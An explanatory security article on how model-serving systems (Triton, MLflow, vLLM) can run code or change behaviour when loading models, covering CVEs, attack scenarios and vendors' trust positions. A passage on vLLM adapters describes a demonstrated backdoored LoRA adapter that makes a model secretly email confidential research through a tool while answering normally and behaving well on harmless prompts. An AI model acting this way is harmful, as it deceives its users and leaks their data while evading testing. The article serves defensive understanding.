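The container's privileges determine what it can do to the host machine. NVIDIA's Triton images include an ordinary user account, so operators don't have to run the server as root, the account with full administrative rights. Kubernetes can also reject pods that request special privileges or access to the host's files. These rules also apply to a custom predictor's image if the administrator enforces them for the namespace rather than relying on each manifest's author to include them.

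Network policies can stop a pod from contacting the internet or other services in the cluster, if the cluster's networking software supports them. They apply to the whole pod, so if the storage initializer needs internet access to download a model from Hugging Face, the model server gets the same access. Operators can avoid this by copying approved models into internal storage first and blocking outside connections from the start.

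Processor and memory limits can keep a hostile model from using up resources that other workloads need. In the Kubeflow example, the storage initializer can use at most one processor core and one gigabyte of memory. The model server needs its own limit, which is usually much higher. These limits don't protect passwords or customers' data.

Kubernetes can also apply an admission policy, a rule that checks each manifest before any container starts. An administrator could use one to allow only images from the organisation's own registry, which would stop a data scientist from deploying a stranger's image as a custom predictor. But if the approved images include Triton with its Python backend, they could still deploy Triton and point it at a stranger's model. To prevent this, the policy would need to restrict the model's address as well as the image.

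## MLflow's model registry and serving process

MLflow is an open-source platform for managing machine-learning models, from the experiments that produce them to the servers that run them. Developers download it more than 60 million times a month, according to MLflow's *The Open Source AI Engineering Platform for Agents, LLMs & Models*. The current release, 3.18.0, came out in early November 2026.

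A TorchServe request gives the location of a model's files. With MLflow, a server can instead request the production version of a model by name, and whoever can edit MLflow's registry decides which files the server gets. Those files can contain code, so someone who can edit the registry may be able to run programs on a serving machine that they have no access to.

### The parts of an MLflow installation

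The tracking server records each training run, including its settings and results. The artifact store, which can be an ordinary folder or cloud storage, holds the model files. The registry gives models names and version numbers, and people usually access it through the tracking server. The scoring server is the only inference server of the four, since it loads a model and answers prediction requests.

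MLflow numbers the models registered under a name in order, starting with version 1. People can attach an alias, such as `champion`, to one version and later move it to another. A server can request a model by version number or by alias. MLflow recommends aliases for deployment because a team can change the model in production by moving the alias, without editing the serving job.

### What a model folder contains

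MLflow saves each model as a folder. For a scikit-learn model, the main contents are:

- `MLmodel`, a settings file that describes how to load the model
- `model.pkl`, the pickled model
- `requirements.txt`, `conda.yaml` and `python_env.yaml`, which describe the Python version and packages that the model needs

The author can also bundle a folder of Python code.

The `MLmodel` file lists the model's "flavors", which are different ways to load it. The scikit-learn flavor returns an ordinary scikit-learn object, while the generic Python function flavor, or PyFunc, returns an object that has the same interface whichever library produced the model. MLflow's scoring server uses PyFunc, so it can serve many kinds of model without separate code for each.

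For PyFunc, the `MLmodel` file must name a loader module, which is a Python module whose `_load_pyfunc` function builds the model from its files. One example is `mlflow.sklearn`, which is part of MLflow. But the model's author can instead name a module from the code bundled with the model, and MLflow will import it.

Custom code in models is a documented feature. Databricks, which created MLflow and sells a hosted version, describes how to deploy "fully custom code as a model". The author writes a `load_context` function for setup and a `predict` function for answering requests, much like the handler in a TorchServe archive.

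### From registration to a running model

When a data scientist logs a model, MLflow writes the model's folder and copies it to the artifact store. Registering the model adds an entry to the registry. The tracking server doesn't need to run the model for either step, but the data scientist's own machine may, because MLflow can load a model while saving it to work out which packages it needs.

Code from the model can reach another machine when someone starts a scoring server with `mlflow models serve` and gives it the model's address. MLflow looks up the version or alias, downloads the folder, and can then create a fresh Python environment and install the listed packages. As with TorchServe's requirements files, installation can run a package's set-up code before MLflow loads the model.

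Next, MLflow adds the bundled code folder to the front of Python's search path and imports the loader module, which runs the module's top-level statements. Because the bundled folder comes first, Python may import a bundled file instead of an installed library with the same name. Checking that the loader module is one of MLflow's own is therefore not enough if the model comes with other code.

MLflow then calls `_load_pyfunc`. If the author saved the model with pickle, the loader unpickles it here, which can also run code. A custom Python model's `load_context` function runs once during setup, and its `predict` function runs for every request.

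### How registry access becomes code execution

Some teams automate the choice of production model. Arm's *Deploy MLflow models as REST APIs* includes a script that searches every version of a model and assigns the `production` alias to the one with the highest recorded accuracy. The scoring server then loads the version with that alias. The person who logs a training run also supplies its accuracy figure, and so can influence which version the server loads.

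Suppose a parcel company uses a model to estimate delivery times. Its scoring host restarts every night and loads whichever version has the `production` alias. An attacker steals a data scientist's MLflow account, which can log runs and register models. The account doesn't give access to the scoring host, and the host's firewall accepts only prediction requests from the company's website.

The attacker downloads the current model, adds a Python file that the loader will import, and registers the result as version 8. If the stolen account can move aliases, the attacker gives version 8 the `production` alias. If the account can't move aliases but the company uses a script like Arm's, the attacker can report an accuracy of 99.9% and let the script move the alias.

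That night, the scoring host looks up the alias, downloads version 8 and imports the attacker's file. The code runs with the permissions of the scoring process, which can read customers' addresses and the password for the orders database.

The scoring host itself fetches the attacker's code from a registry the company trusts, so rules about incoming connections don't help. Requesting version 7 by number would have stopped this attack, but someone would have to edit the serving job for every update. A person could also approve each alias change, but approval based on accuracy figures alone would have let version 8 through.

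A fixed version number doesn't protect against someone who can overwrite that version's files. Averlon's *CVE-2026-2651* describes a bug that allowed such overwrites when the tracking server handled files on behalf of the artifact store. MLflow didn't check users' permissions for large uploads sent in several parts, so one user could replace another user's model and wait for somebody to load it. Version 3.10.0 fixed the bug.

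Attackers could also tamper with a model after its download. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-4137* (2026), MLflow versions before 3.11.0 set overly broad permissions on some temporary folders, so a local user could alter a model there before MLflow unpickled it. The risk was greatest on machines that shared storage over a network, where users of other machines could also have this access.

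Administrators can use role-based permissions to reduce the number of accounts that could carry out the parcel company attack. MLflow 3.17.0 extended these permissions to training runs and model versions, among other things. They are less useful against an attacker who gets past the login, and MLflow has had hard-coded default credentials as well as flaws that attackers can exploit without an account, such as CVE-2026-64849.

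### Malicious models in 2024 and 2026

The security company HiddenLayer published a series of reports in June 2024 about MLflow models that run code when loaded. In an example from *SAI Security Advisory* (2024), an attacker registers a PyFunc model, and its code runs on the victim's machine when the victim loads it from the registry. The attacker needs permission to upload a model.

The same problem affected many kinds of model because MLflow's loaders for them all used pickle. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* has separate entries for PyFunc, scikit-learn, PyTorch, TensorFlow, LightGBM, LangChain and pmdarima models. PyTorch models had been affected since MLflow 0.5.0 and PyFunc models since 0.9.0. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting mlflow package* (2024) listed no fixed version for the PyFunc problem. A fix would have been difficult because MLflow could not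 stop unpickling these files without refusing models users had already saved.

HiddenLayer's next report, *Arbitrary Code Execution via Attacker-Controlled loader_module* (2026), describes a method that doesn't need a pickle. A model can name its own Python file as the loader module, which MLflow then imports. The report, published on September 8, 2026, identifies the vulnerability as CVE-2026-79721 and gives it a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. It affects every MLflow version since 0.0.1. The public record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79721* (2026) gave no upper limit on the affected versions when it came out.

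HiddenLayer objects that MLflow imports the module without a trust check or a list of acceptable modules. But the feature was working as described in MLflow's documentation, which already instructed authors to name a module for MLflow to import. Authors who package custom code need it to run. The label "vulnerability" makes more sense from the point of view of the person loading the model, who may download what looks like a scikit-learn model without knowing that its settings file can specify a different loader.

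As of April 2026, MLflow's security policy covered supported versions and how to report bugs, but not whether MLflow should protect users from an untrusted model. PyTorch's policy for TorchServe did address that question. MLflow's maintainers had stopped accepting reports through bounty platforms such as huntr because of the volume of poor AI-generated ones.

### Bugs in the tracking server and serving commands

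Other flaws in MLflow are clearly bugs. The most serious for loading is CVE-2025-11201, which let an attacker run code on the tracking server without logging in. According to Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Model Creation Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), MLflow failed to check a model file path supplied by the caller before using it. The attacker's code ran with the permissions of the tracking server's account, and nobody had to load a malicious model.

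The Zero Day Initiative, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, reported this flaw to MLflow in May 2025 and published it in October, after MLflow had released a fix. Its severity score was 8.1 rather than higher partly because the attack was relatively difficult to carry out. The advisory links to the code change but gives no version number. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-11201* lists versions before 3.0.0 as affected, but a language model wrote it, so operators of older servers should check for the code change.

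A longer series of bugs involved the `source` field of a registry entry, which gives the location of a version's files. An attacker who set this field to a location on the tracking server could request the "model files" from MLflow and receive the server's private files. MLflow's developers stopped accepting local file addresses in this field, but GitLab's list for 2024 includes several ways to bypass such checks with unusual characters.

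Another way around the source check appeared in 2026. MLflow also uses the registry to store prompts for language models, and a request that marked an entry as a prompt skipped the check. According to Corgea's *MLflow allows an unauthenticated remote attacker to read arbitrary files*, this worked without an account in version 3.9.0 and earlier. The flaw let an attacker read files rather than run code, but if one of the files contained the password for the artifact store, the attacker could use it to replace a model.

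Two more 2026 advisories involve commands that MLflow builds while starting a server. One concerns MLServer, which MLflow can use instead of its own scoring server. MLflow inserted the model's address into a shell command without checking it, so the address could include a command that the shell would run. Corgea's *Mlflow* gives this bug, CVE-2026-0596, a score of 9.6. It warns especially about a highly privileged service that loads models from a folder where less privileged users can write.

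The other bug was in the code that sets up a model's container. When an operator chose to install packages into the existing environment, MLflow copied entries from `python_env.yaml` into a shell command, so a malicious model could run commands through its dependency list. GitLab lists version 3.8.0 as affected.

High scores and the word "injection" can make these bugs sound worse than they are for someone already loading untrusted models. Anyone who can write to the folder in the first case can probably put a malicious model there, and the author in the second case could have used the loader module instead. The fixes still matter because a reviewer might not think to look for commands in these places, as with BentoML's package lists.

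### The pickle switch and how models got around it

After the earlier reports of malicious models, MLflow added the setting `MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION`. Turning it off was supposed to make MLflow refuse pickled models, but each loader had to check the setting separately, and some didn't.

The loader for statsmodels, a statistics library, didn't check the MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION setting. SecureLayer7's *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE* lists versions from 2.1.0 up to the fix in 3.15.0 as affected. For people who can't upgrade, SecureLayer7 recommends turning pickle off and restricting who can upload models. Only restricting uploads would stop this attack, because the affected loader ignores the pickle setting.

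*MLflow DSPy Pickle Deserialization Bypass*, on Hugging Face, demonstrates a flaw in MLflow's loader for DSPy, a library for building programs around language models. In the demonstration, MLflow raised the expected error about pickle files only after the malicious code had run, so an operator who saw the error might have concluded that the setting had worked. Versions up to 3.12.0 were affected. According to Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes*, release 3.18.0 moved a similar check in the PyTorch loader so that it runs before MLflow imports a module specified in the model.

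These gaps were easy to exploit because the model's own `MLmodel` file specifies the loader. A company that never used statsmodels could still have been attacked with a model that specified the statsmodels loader, provided the library was installed. Turning off pickle was useful, but it did not make untrusted PyFunc models safe to load. Even if every MLflow loader had checked the setting correctly, a model could have specified a loader from its bundled code and avoided pickle entirely.

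### What MLflow 3.18.0 can refuse

MLflow 3.18.0 replaces the pickle switch with a broader setting, `MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION`, which is on by default so that existing models keep working. According to MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format*, turning it off blocks pickled models, models with bundled code, models that consist of a Python file, models from the Transformers library that need custom code, and models stored in a folder that Python searches for modules.

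Turning the setting off also blocks every PyFunc model, even one with no custom code, because a PyFunc model always specifies the module that loads it. This also disables `mlflow models serve`, which uses PyFunc. An operator who wants the protection has to write or adopt a server that uses a specific loader, such as `mlflow.pytorch.load_model()`. The parcel company therefore couldn't turn the setting off on its scoring host without changing how it serves models.

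Operators could easily miss the change. The setting appears in the full list of changes for MLflow 3.18.0 but not in the highlights, which cover tools for AI agents. Turning off the old pickle switch still blocks only pickled models, so someone who did that before upgrading may wrongly assume they have the new protection.

A server with the setting off needs models in a format that its loaders accept. For scikit-learn, MLflow supports skops, a format that doesn't use pickle. Models with custom or third-party types need a class allowlist. In MLflow's examples, the person saving the model writes that list, so an operator shouldn't assume that anyone else has reviewed it.

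PyTorch models can use the pt2 format, which stores the model as a graph of operations, but PyTorch's own loader still unpickles parts of the file without restrictions. When code execution is off, MLflow therefore first checks that PyTorch's weights-only unpickler would accept every record in the file. This check needs PyTorch 2.10 or later because the unpickler has known flaws in older versions. Users also can't load a pt2 model saved on one GPU onto a different GPU or a CPU.

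For LangChain and custom Python models, MLflow's pickle-free option still executes code, because it saves the Python source and runs it during loading. This makes the model easier to review but doesn't restrict what it can do. MLflow plans to make the pickle-free formats the default in a later release. Even then, an attacker can still choose pickle unless the machine that loads the model rejects it.

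On Databricks' hosted platform, MLflow skips most of these checks even if an operator has turned code execution off, on the grounds that Databricks protects stored models from unauthorised changes. That protection is a good defence against someone who breaks into the artifact store, but it doesn't help if a stranger wrote the model and an employee uploaded it, or if the attacker is using a stolen account with upload permission.

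MLflow's settings do less to limit where models come from. An older edition of the MLflow documentation lists `MLFLOW_ALLOW_FILE_URI_AS_MODEL_VERSION_SOURCE`, which controls whether a registry entry can point to a local file address and is off by default. Leaving it off helps protect private files on the tracking server. However, this blocks only one type of address and doesn't let the operator specify which storage locations a scoring server may use, so the setting isn't a source allowlist.

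## Remote code and adapters in language-model servers

An operator starts vLLM, an engine for running large language models, by giving it the name of a model on Hugging Face. Most models there consist of weights and settings, but some also include Python files, which vLLM will download and run if the operator has allowed remote code. Once running, vLLM can also load adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how the model behaves and can do serious harm without running any code on the server.

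### Why some models come with Python files

vLLM relies on transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, to run remote code. Transformers already includes code for a long list of architectures. If a model uses one of them, its repository needs only weights and settings.

A lab with a new architecture can contribute its code to transformers, but users then have to wait for a new release and install it. If the lab publishes Python files with the weights instead, people can use the model straight away. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes a Python file that defines the model's configuration class. Transformers now has its own version of that class, but old instructions to allow remote code may still circulate.

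A model with an ordinary architecture can still come with remote code, because its tokenizer may need it. A tokenizer splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number that the model takes as input. Transformers can handle most tokenizers with its own code and a data file, but an author who splits text in an unusual way may have to write a new Python class.

### From config.json to a running class

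A program loads a model by calling `from_pretrained` with the model's name. Transformers then reads the model's settings from `config.json`. If the model has its own code, this file should contain an `auto_map` entry that lists the Python classes to use. For example, the entry might map the general-purpose loader `AutoModel` to the class `ResnetModel` in `modeling_resnet.py`.

According to Hugging Face's *Customizing models*, an `auto_map` entry can also start with the name of another repository, in which case the code comes from there. So loading a model can run remote code even if the model's own repository contains no Python files.

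In a version of Hugging Face's transformers library from before release 5, the code in *dynamic_module_utils.py* then downloads the Python file and searches its text for import statements. If the machine lacks a package that the file needs, loading stops and the user sees an error message with a suggested pip command. TorchServe can install a model's packages itself, but transformers leaves that to the user.

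The library then copies the file, along with any companion files it imports, into a folder for downloaded modules. It imports the file from there, which runs the file's top-level statements, and returns the class named in `auto_map`. Transformers creates a model from this class and loads the weights. The class's `forward` method then runs each time the model processes an input. A hostile author can put code at any of these points.

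### What the trust flag permits

The `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether transformers may import this code. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* lists the default as False and advises users to choose True only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read.

When the flag is set to True, the code can do anything the server's process can do. The flag has no intermediate setting that would let a file define a new layer type but prevent it from opening a network connection.

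With `trust_remote_code=False`, transformers should not import any Python that comes with the model. It uses its own code for the architecture if it has any, and otherwise does not load the model. The setting does not block other routes to code execution, such as pickled weights, and bugs in loading software have sometimes let the model's Python run anyway.

A program can also leave the flag unset. In the older source file, transformers then used its own code if it could. Otherwise it showed a permission prompt at the terminal, which timed out after 15 seconds. The prompt makes sense on a laptop, but a server usually has nobody at the terminal to answer it.

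The word "remote" is slightly misleading, because `auto_map` also works for a model in a local folder. Copying a model into a company's own storage removes the dependence on Hugging Face's site, but it also copies the Python files along with the weights.

### Pinning a revision

Hugging Face stores models in Git, which records every change as a commit. By default, transformers loads the latest commit on the main branch, so the code a server runs can change even if its operator changes nothing. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends that users of custom models specify a revision, which can be a branch, a tag or a commit hash. Only a hash always refers to the same files, because a repository's owner can move a branch or a tag.

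Pinning to a commit hash helps against someone who hijacks a respected author's account, because the server keeps using the older files. It doesn't help if the chosen commit was already malicious. Even harmless-looking pinned code can download something else while it runs.

If `auto_map` points to a different repository, pinning the model doesn't pin the code. Transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`, for this case. In the older source file, Transformers uses the model's revision for the code only if both come from the same repository. An operator who pins a model and leaves `code_revision` empty could therefore get new code at the next restart.

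Pinned code can also change on the server's disk. For models from Hugging Face's site, the code in the older source file checks only whether the module folder already contains a file with the right name, not whether its contents match the download. Someone who can write to that folder could edit the pinned code, and the next import would run the edited version.

### How vLLM inherits the problem

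vLLM has its own fast implementations of many architectures. vLLM uses one of these by default if it can, and otherwise falls back to the transformers implementation. A model that neither project supports can still run if its `config.json` has an `auto_map` entry for `AutoModel`, according to vLLM's *Supported Models*, and if the operator has started vLLM with `--trust-remote-code`, which is off by default.

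According to an older edition of the same guide, vLLM loads the configuration, loads the Python class named in `auto_map`, and then checks that the class is compatible. It therefore imports the model's code before it can reject an incompatible model.

The log can also be misleading. A function in vLLM checks the trust flag and then calls the transformers loader. If anything goes wrong, the function logs a warning that it was unable to load the class and returns nothing. A hostile file could run malicious code during the import and then deliberately cause an error, so an operator who read the warning might think that nothing had run.

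The `--trust-remote-code` flag applies to whichever model and tokenizer vLLM loads at start-up. Suppose an engineer adds the flag to a company's standard start-up file because one model needs remote code. If a colleague later changes the model's name in that file, the server can run code from the new model's repository, probably without the colleague realizing it. Changing the separate `--tokenizer` option can have the same effect, since it can name a different repository from the model's.

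vLLM also has separate options for pinning the model, its code and its tokenizer. A careful operator who allows remote code needs to check all three.

Operators who run vLLM on KServe can set these options in a manifest, as Red Hat's examples do. Anyone who can edit the manifest's arguments can change the model's name and turn on the trust flag in the same edit.

Loading a model's weights can run code even when the flag is off. By default, vLLM looks for safetensors files and, if it finds none, falls back to PyTorch's older format, which uses pickle. GitLab's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) describes how a malicious model's weights could run code on a vLLM server when loaded. vLLM's developers first responded by turning on PyTorch's weights-only mode, but that mode also had a flaw before PyTorch 2.6.0. Setting vLLM's load format to safetensors instead of automatic should prevent the fallback.

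### What an adapter changes

Retraining a language model for a new task normally produces a complete new set of weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) produces a much smaller file because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a correction to some of them.

Suppose one layer of a model uses a grid of weights, *W*, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains a tall, narrow grid *B* and a short, wide grid *A*. Multiplying them gives a correction the same size as *W*, and the model then uses

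*W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

where *r*, the rank, is the width of *B* and the height of *A*, and α sets the strength of the correction. With a rank of 16, *A* and *B* together contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original.

One server can therefore hold a single base model and many adapters, perhaps one for each customer or task. *LoRA Adapters*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo serving software, describes this as a way to serve specialised models without duplicating the base weights. In vLLM, an application chooses an adapter by putting the adapter's name in the request in place of the base model's name.

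### Loading adapters while vLLM is running

An operator can specify adapters when starting vLLM, or enable two endpoints that load and unload them later. The load endpoint takes a name and a path to the adapter's files. Once an adapter loads, anyone who can send ordinary requests to the server can use it. The unload endpoint removes an adapter by name.

A caller can also replace an adapter that is already in use. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* says this is useful in reinforcement learning, where a training program keeps producing new weights and swaps them in without interrupting the server. The adapter keeps its name, so an application that uses it has no obvious sign of the change.

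vLLM can even load adapters without a request to the load endpoint. If the operator enables a plugin called a LoRA resolver, a request for an unfamiliar adapter makes vLLM look for it. One resolver searches a local folder, and another downloads adapters from a list of Hugging Face repositories. Someone who can add files to one of those places can then load an adapter by asking the model an ordinary question. vLLM's developers warn against using the Hugging Face resolver in production.

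Runtime loading is off by default. vLLM's *Security* calls it "not a secure operation" and advises operators to restrict the endpoints to trusted administrators. An earlier edition of the vLLM adapter guide said more mildly that runtime loading was risky in production because users might take part in managing adapters.

Red Hat says the setting that enables runtime loading must never appear in a production manifest, and recommends loading approved adapters at start-up. But the *Lora Dynamic Loading* guide for AIBrix, which manages vLLM on Kubernetes, requires the same setting. Red Hat's advice is easy to follow for a company with a few stable adapters, but a company that adds adapters for new customers every day would have to keep restarting its servers. That gives it a reason to accept the risk and protect the endpoints in other ways.

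### How a file of numbers can do harm

An adapter in safetensors format stores arrays of numbers and cannot store functions. vLLM's warning is still justified, because loading an adapter can change the model's behaviour and the loading process can access files and networks.

The clearest example of changed behaviour is a demonstration that Red Hat published in September 2026, reproducing earlier research by originsec. It used a 35-megabyte adapter for a small Qwen model with about half a billion parameters. The adapter took six and a half minutes to train on one consumer graphics card.

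Of the 270 training examples, 130 taught the model to email confidential drug research to an outside address and then answer normally, without mentioning the email. The other 140 showed harmless behaviour, including legitimate emails to colleagues. They taught the model to keep sending ordinary emails, because someone would soon have noticed if it always refused, and to leak only when the content was confidential.

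Red Hat loaded the adapter through vLLM's load endpoint and tried four prompts. The model behaved normally on two harmless prompts and leaked data on two containing confidential research. The base model leaked nothing. Four prompts are too few to estimate how reliably the attack works, but they show that it can work and that a few routine tests might miss it.

With the adapter loaded, the model generated a call to an email tool, and the surrounding application carried it out. The adapter itself never contacted the network, and the tool in the demonstration only wrote to a file. The same adapter would be much less dangerous in an application that gives the model no tools, although it could still be trained to make the model give wrong or harmful answers.

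Red Hat compares the open load endpoint to an "arbitrary-code-injection interface for model behavior". The comparison is confusing because the demonstration did not run any of the attacker's code on the server. Red Hat also says that an attacker could load an adapter without modifying any file on disk. However, vLLM must be able to read the adapter's files, so an attacker who can reach only the load endpoint needs a way to put them where vLLM can read them, or a suitable adapter that is already there.

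A load request can cause unwanted file and network access because the caller chooses a location and the server opens it with its own permissions. In NVIDIA's Dynamo, the location can be a local folder, an Amazon S3 address or a Hugging Face repository, and the worker that loads the adapter can have S3 credentials. A caller without access to a private S3 folder might therefore be able to get the worker to fetch an adapter from it, and then use the adapter.

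This is less powerful than being able to read any file, because the server tries to load the files as an adapter and doesn't send their contents back to the caller. Error messages might still reveal whether a path exists.

An adapter can lead to code execution only if something else allows it, such as a bug in the loading software, an unsafe adapter format, or an application that runs code the model writes. For example, vLLM has an optional demonstration tool that runs model-written Python inside a Docker container. If the tool is enabled, a malicious adapter could make the model write harmful programs, which the tool would then run. According to vLLM, the container has no network isolation by default and may be able to reach internal services.

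Leaving the trust flag off blocks remote code, but it doesn't stop an adapter from changing the model's behaviour. Testing that behaviour may catch a bad adapter, but won't reliably find malicious Python. A company that loads both remote code and adapters from unknown sources needs to check the code and test the model's behaviour.

### Compiled models in vLLM's cache

vLLM also loads files that it created itself. Before running a model, it can compile parts of it into faster code for the machine's GPU. Compiling takes time, so by default vLLM saves the results in a cache folder and reuses them at the next start.

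The cache can contain compiled models and small GPU programs written in the Triton language, which is unrelated to NVIDIA's inference server of the same name. vLLM reads cached files without a cryptographic check that they are unchanged, and the vLLM project says that some of the formats can run arbitrary code. Anyone who can write to the cache folder may therefore be able to run code on the server.

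This attack works even with a harmless model. The operator could choose a well-known model, pin its revision, use safetensors and refuse remote code, and vLLM would still load an altered file from the cache.

The danger is greatest when several machines share a cache to avoid compiling the same model on each one. An attacker who takes over a machine running experimental models could alter the cache, and a production server could then load the altered files when it restarts. vLLM recommends that only the account running the server have access to the cache folder, and that shared cache files come from a trusted build system.

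An operator can turn off vLLM's compile cache, though the server will then start more slowly. With that cache off, the Triton language uses its own cache in the account's home folder, so that folder needs protection too.

### Plugins that add routes

Another way to get code into vLLM is to install a plugin, a Python package that extends the server. An endpoint plugin adds addresses that applications can send requests to. A company might use one to add an administrative page without editing vLLM's source code.

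vLLM's *Endpoint Plugins* explains that the plugin runs at two points during start-up. It first registers its addresses, before the engine that runs the model exists. Later it usually receives a connection to the engine, which it can use to call functions in the processes that run the model.

A plugin can also register an address that vLLM already uses. vLLM doesn't check for conflicts, and the plugin's version takes precedence. A hostile plugin could take over the address for chat requests, copy every conversation and pass the requests on without users noticing. Even a well-meaning plugin could accidentally replace a core function.

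vLLM loads an endpoint plugin only if the operator names it. Its general plugins, which can add new model types and run in every worker process, load automatically by default if someone has installed them. A company that installs a large collection of Python packages could therefore get a general plugin it never meant to use, and vLLM would run the plugin's code at the next start.

The two kinds of plugin often come together because an endpoint plugin may need new functions in the worker processes. Naming the endpoint plugin doesn't mean an operator has reviewed the one that adds those functions, so the vLLM project tells operators to examine both.

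## The view that loading is trusted and operators must guard it

vLLM's developers tell operators to restrict who can load adapters and to examine plugins, which leaves the safety of loading to whoever runs the server. The developers of Triton, TorchServe, TensorFlow and PyTorch take much the same position in their security policies. They don't deny that loading a model can run code. They regard this as normal, and expect operators to treat the ability to load models as a privilege.

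None of them sets out the whole argument in one place, but it goes roughly like this:

- A model is a program, so loading one is like installing software.
- People use these servers because they are flexible, and developers couldn't stop models from running code without removing features that users need.
- An inference server is an internal component, and other software should stand between it and strangers.
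- The surrounding platform is the right place to check who is calling, because it already does this for the organisation's other services.
- Therefore operators must decide who may load models and which ones. If the server then runs a model's code, it is working correctly.

### Models as programs

TensorFlow's developers write in their security policy that using an untrusted model is "equivalent to running untrusted code". Some TensorFlow graph operations are powerful enough that users should assume an untrusted model can do anything the process running it can do. Digregorio and colleagues cite research that used TensorFlow's own functions to access files and the network during inference.

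TensorFlow's developers extend the warning to checkpoints, which store a model's saved values but no code. If a program builds a file path from text stored in a checkpoint, whoever wrote the checkpoint can choose which file the program opens.

PyTorch's policy in version 2.6.0 also describes models as programs, but it treats some as more dangerous than others. It recommends publishing a model's weights separately from its Python code. It ranks safetensors as the safest and most limited format, and describes weights-only loading as secure "to our knowledge" but with a larger attack surface than safetensors. It tells users never to load an untrusted checkpoint with weights-only mode off.

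When Digregorio and colleagues reported a flaw in Keras's safe mode, Google's security team replied that a truly safe mode isn't really possible in Python, because "models are code".

On this view, loading a model is like installing software. When an administrator installs a program, the operating system runs it, and nobody reports this as a bug. The administrator stays safe by choosing where programs come from and limiting who can install them. PyTorch's advice to audit the Python in a TorchServe archive, or get the archive from a trusted source, follows the same logic. Operators can also write plugins that scan archives with tools such as ClamAV or Fickling. PyTorch adds that running TorchServe in a container "does not guarantee isolation" from a hostile archive.

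### A server behind a gateway

NVIDIA writes in its deployment guide that security "is the responsibility of the developer building and deploying that solution". It describes Triton as primarily a microservice, a small service inside a larger application. NVIDIA expects a gateway to receive outside requests, check who sent them, and handle encryption and load balancing, so that Triton receives "only trusted, validated requests".

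There are good practical reasons to leave access control to operators. A bank, for instance, probably already has a system that records which team each employee belongs to and cancels their access when they leave. If every inference server kept its own list of users, the bank would have to update every list and would eventually miss one. Developers can also embed Triton directly in another application, in which case there may be no network caller to check.

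As well as relying on the gateway, NVIDIA leaves dynamic updates off by default and warns that they "can lead to arbitrary code execution". It gives the same warning about the folders from which Triton loads native libraries for backends, caches and repository agents (add-ons that process a model's files before loading). Operators who need load requests can require a shared secret for that part of the interface.

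Anyscale, the company behind Ray, gives the most complete defence of this view. Ray runs Python programs across many machines. It isn't an inference server, but its developers faced the same complaint in 2023, when security researchers published five vulnerabilities in it. Anyscale replied in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that Ray's purpose is to run other people's code remotely.

One of the five let a malformed web request run code through Ray's dashboard. Anyscale fixed it but declined to call it a vulnerability, because anyone who could send that request could also ask Ray to run the same code. Another was Ray's lack of authentication, which Anyscale didn't consider a bug. Anyscale feared that a login would provide "the facade of security", and that users would rely on it instead of isolating their clusters.

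That fear is reasonable. An operator who sees a login page may decide that a server is safe to put on the internet, even though one leaked password would give a stranger control of the whole cluster. But this is a reason not to rely on a login alone, and Anyscale conceded in the same post that authentication could be useful as an extra layer.

The approach works best when someone builds the surrounding protection. Red Hat says version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI workloads, enforces Ray's recommended network restrictions by default. A team that installs Ray on its own machines has to set up equivalent restrictions itself.

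### What the developers will and won't fix

These policies affect which vulnerability reports developers accept. TensorFlow's developers recognise a vulnerability only if it occurs in a use they describe as safe. A memory error in an operation, for example, counts only if an attacker could exploit it through a harmless, production-quality model. If several customers share a server and one customer's model reads another's data, TensorFlow's developers hold the operator responsible for the missing isolation.

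PyTorch has a similar list of exclusions, which covers untrusted models and its distributed computing features. Those features split a job across machines and, for speed, don't check who is sending the work. GitLab's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) records that an advisory about one of them was withdrawn because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch". In *CVE-2024-48063*, the security team of the Linux distribution Debian calls a similar report a non-issue because PyTorch documents the feature as intended only for internal communication.

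This saves developers from having to "fix" something they can't remove. But many organisations find security problems by scanning for known CVEs. A scan won't report a dangerous configuration that has no CVE, so the operator has to learn about it from the documentation.

### The database administrator

The same dispute arose over PostgreSQL, a widely used database. A database superuser can make PostgreSQL run a program on its host machine, and in 2019 this feature received a CVE number. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2019-9193* (2019) rejects the vulnerability report because only superusers and members of one special role can use the feature, and by design there is no security boundary between a superuser and the operating-system account that runs the database.

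Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, wrote on the project's mailing list that PostgreSQL could hardly offer some of its features if its developers tried to maintain such a boundary. His example was untrusted procedural languages, which let a superuser write database functions that can reach the rest of the system.

I think few people would call PostgreSQL unsafe just because its administrators can run programs, and the same reasoning applies to an inference server where people whose job is to load models can run code.

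But the comparison with PostgreSQL gives weaker support for leaving all access checks to the platform, because PostgreSQL itself distinguishes superusers from ordinary users. A shop can therefore give its website an account that reads orders but can't run programs. Triton leaves that distinction to a gateway or a shared secret.

PostgreSQL also will not run as root, which limits what a stolen superuser account can do to the machine. With Triton, the operator has to choose a non-root account when starting the container.

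### Warnings that operators may not see

Operators can only guard against a danger they know about. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them the study was about security. They showed participants a script that loaded a PyTorch model with weights-only mode off, which PyTorch says never to do with an untrusted file. Only 28 (52.8%) chose code execution as a concern, compared with 44 (83%) for a Keras script with `safe_mode=False`.

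The difference may come partly from the names, since turning off "safe mode" sounds more dangerous than turning off "weights only". The survey was small and asked about short scripts rather than running servers, so it doesn't show what Triton or TorchServe operators know. Siddiq and colleagues also suggest that a platform's good reputation may lead users to overlook warnings or switch off protections, but they assumed this rather than measuring it.

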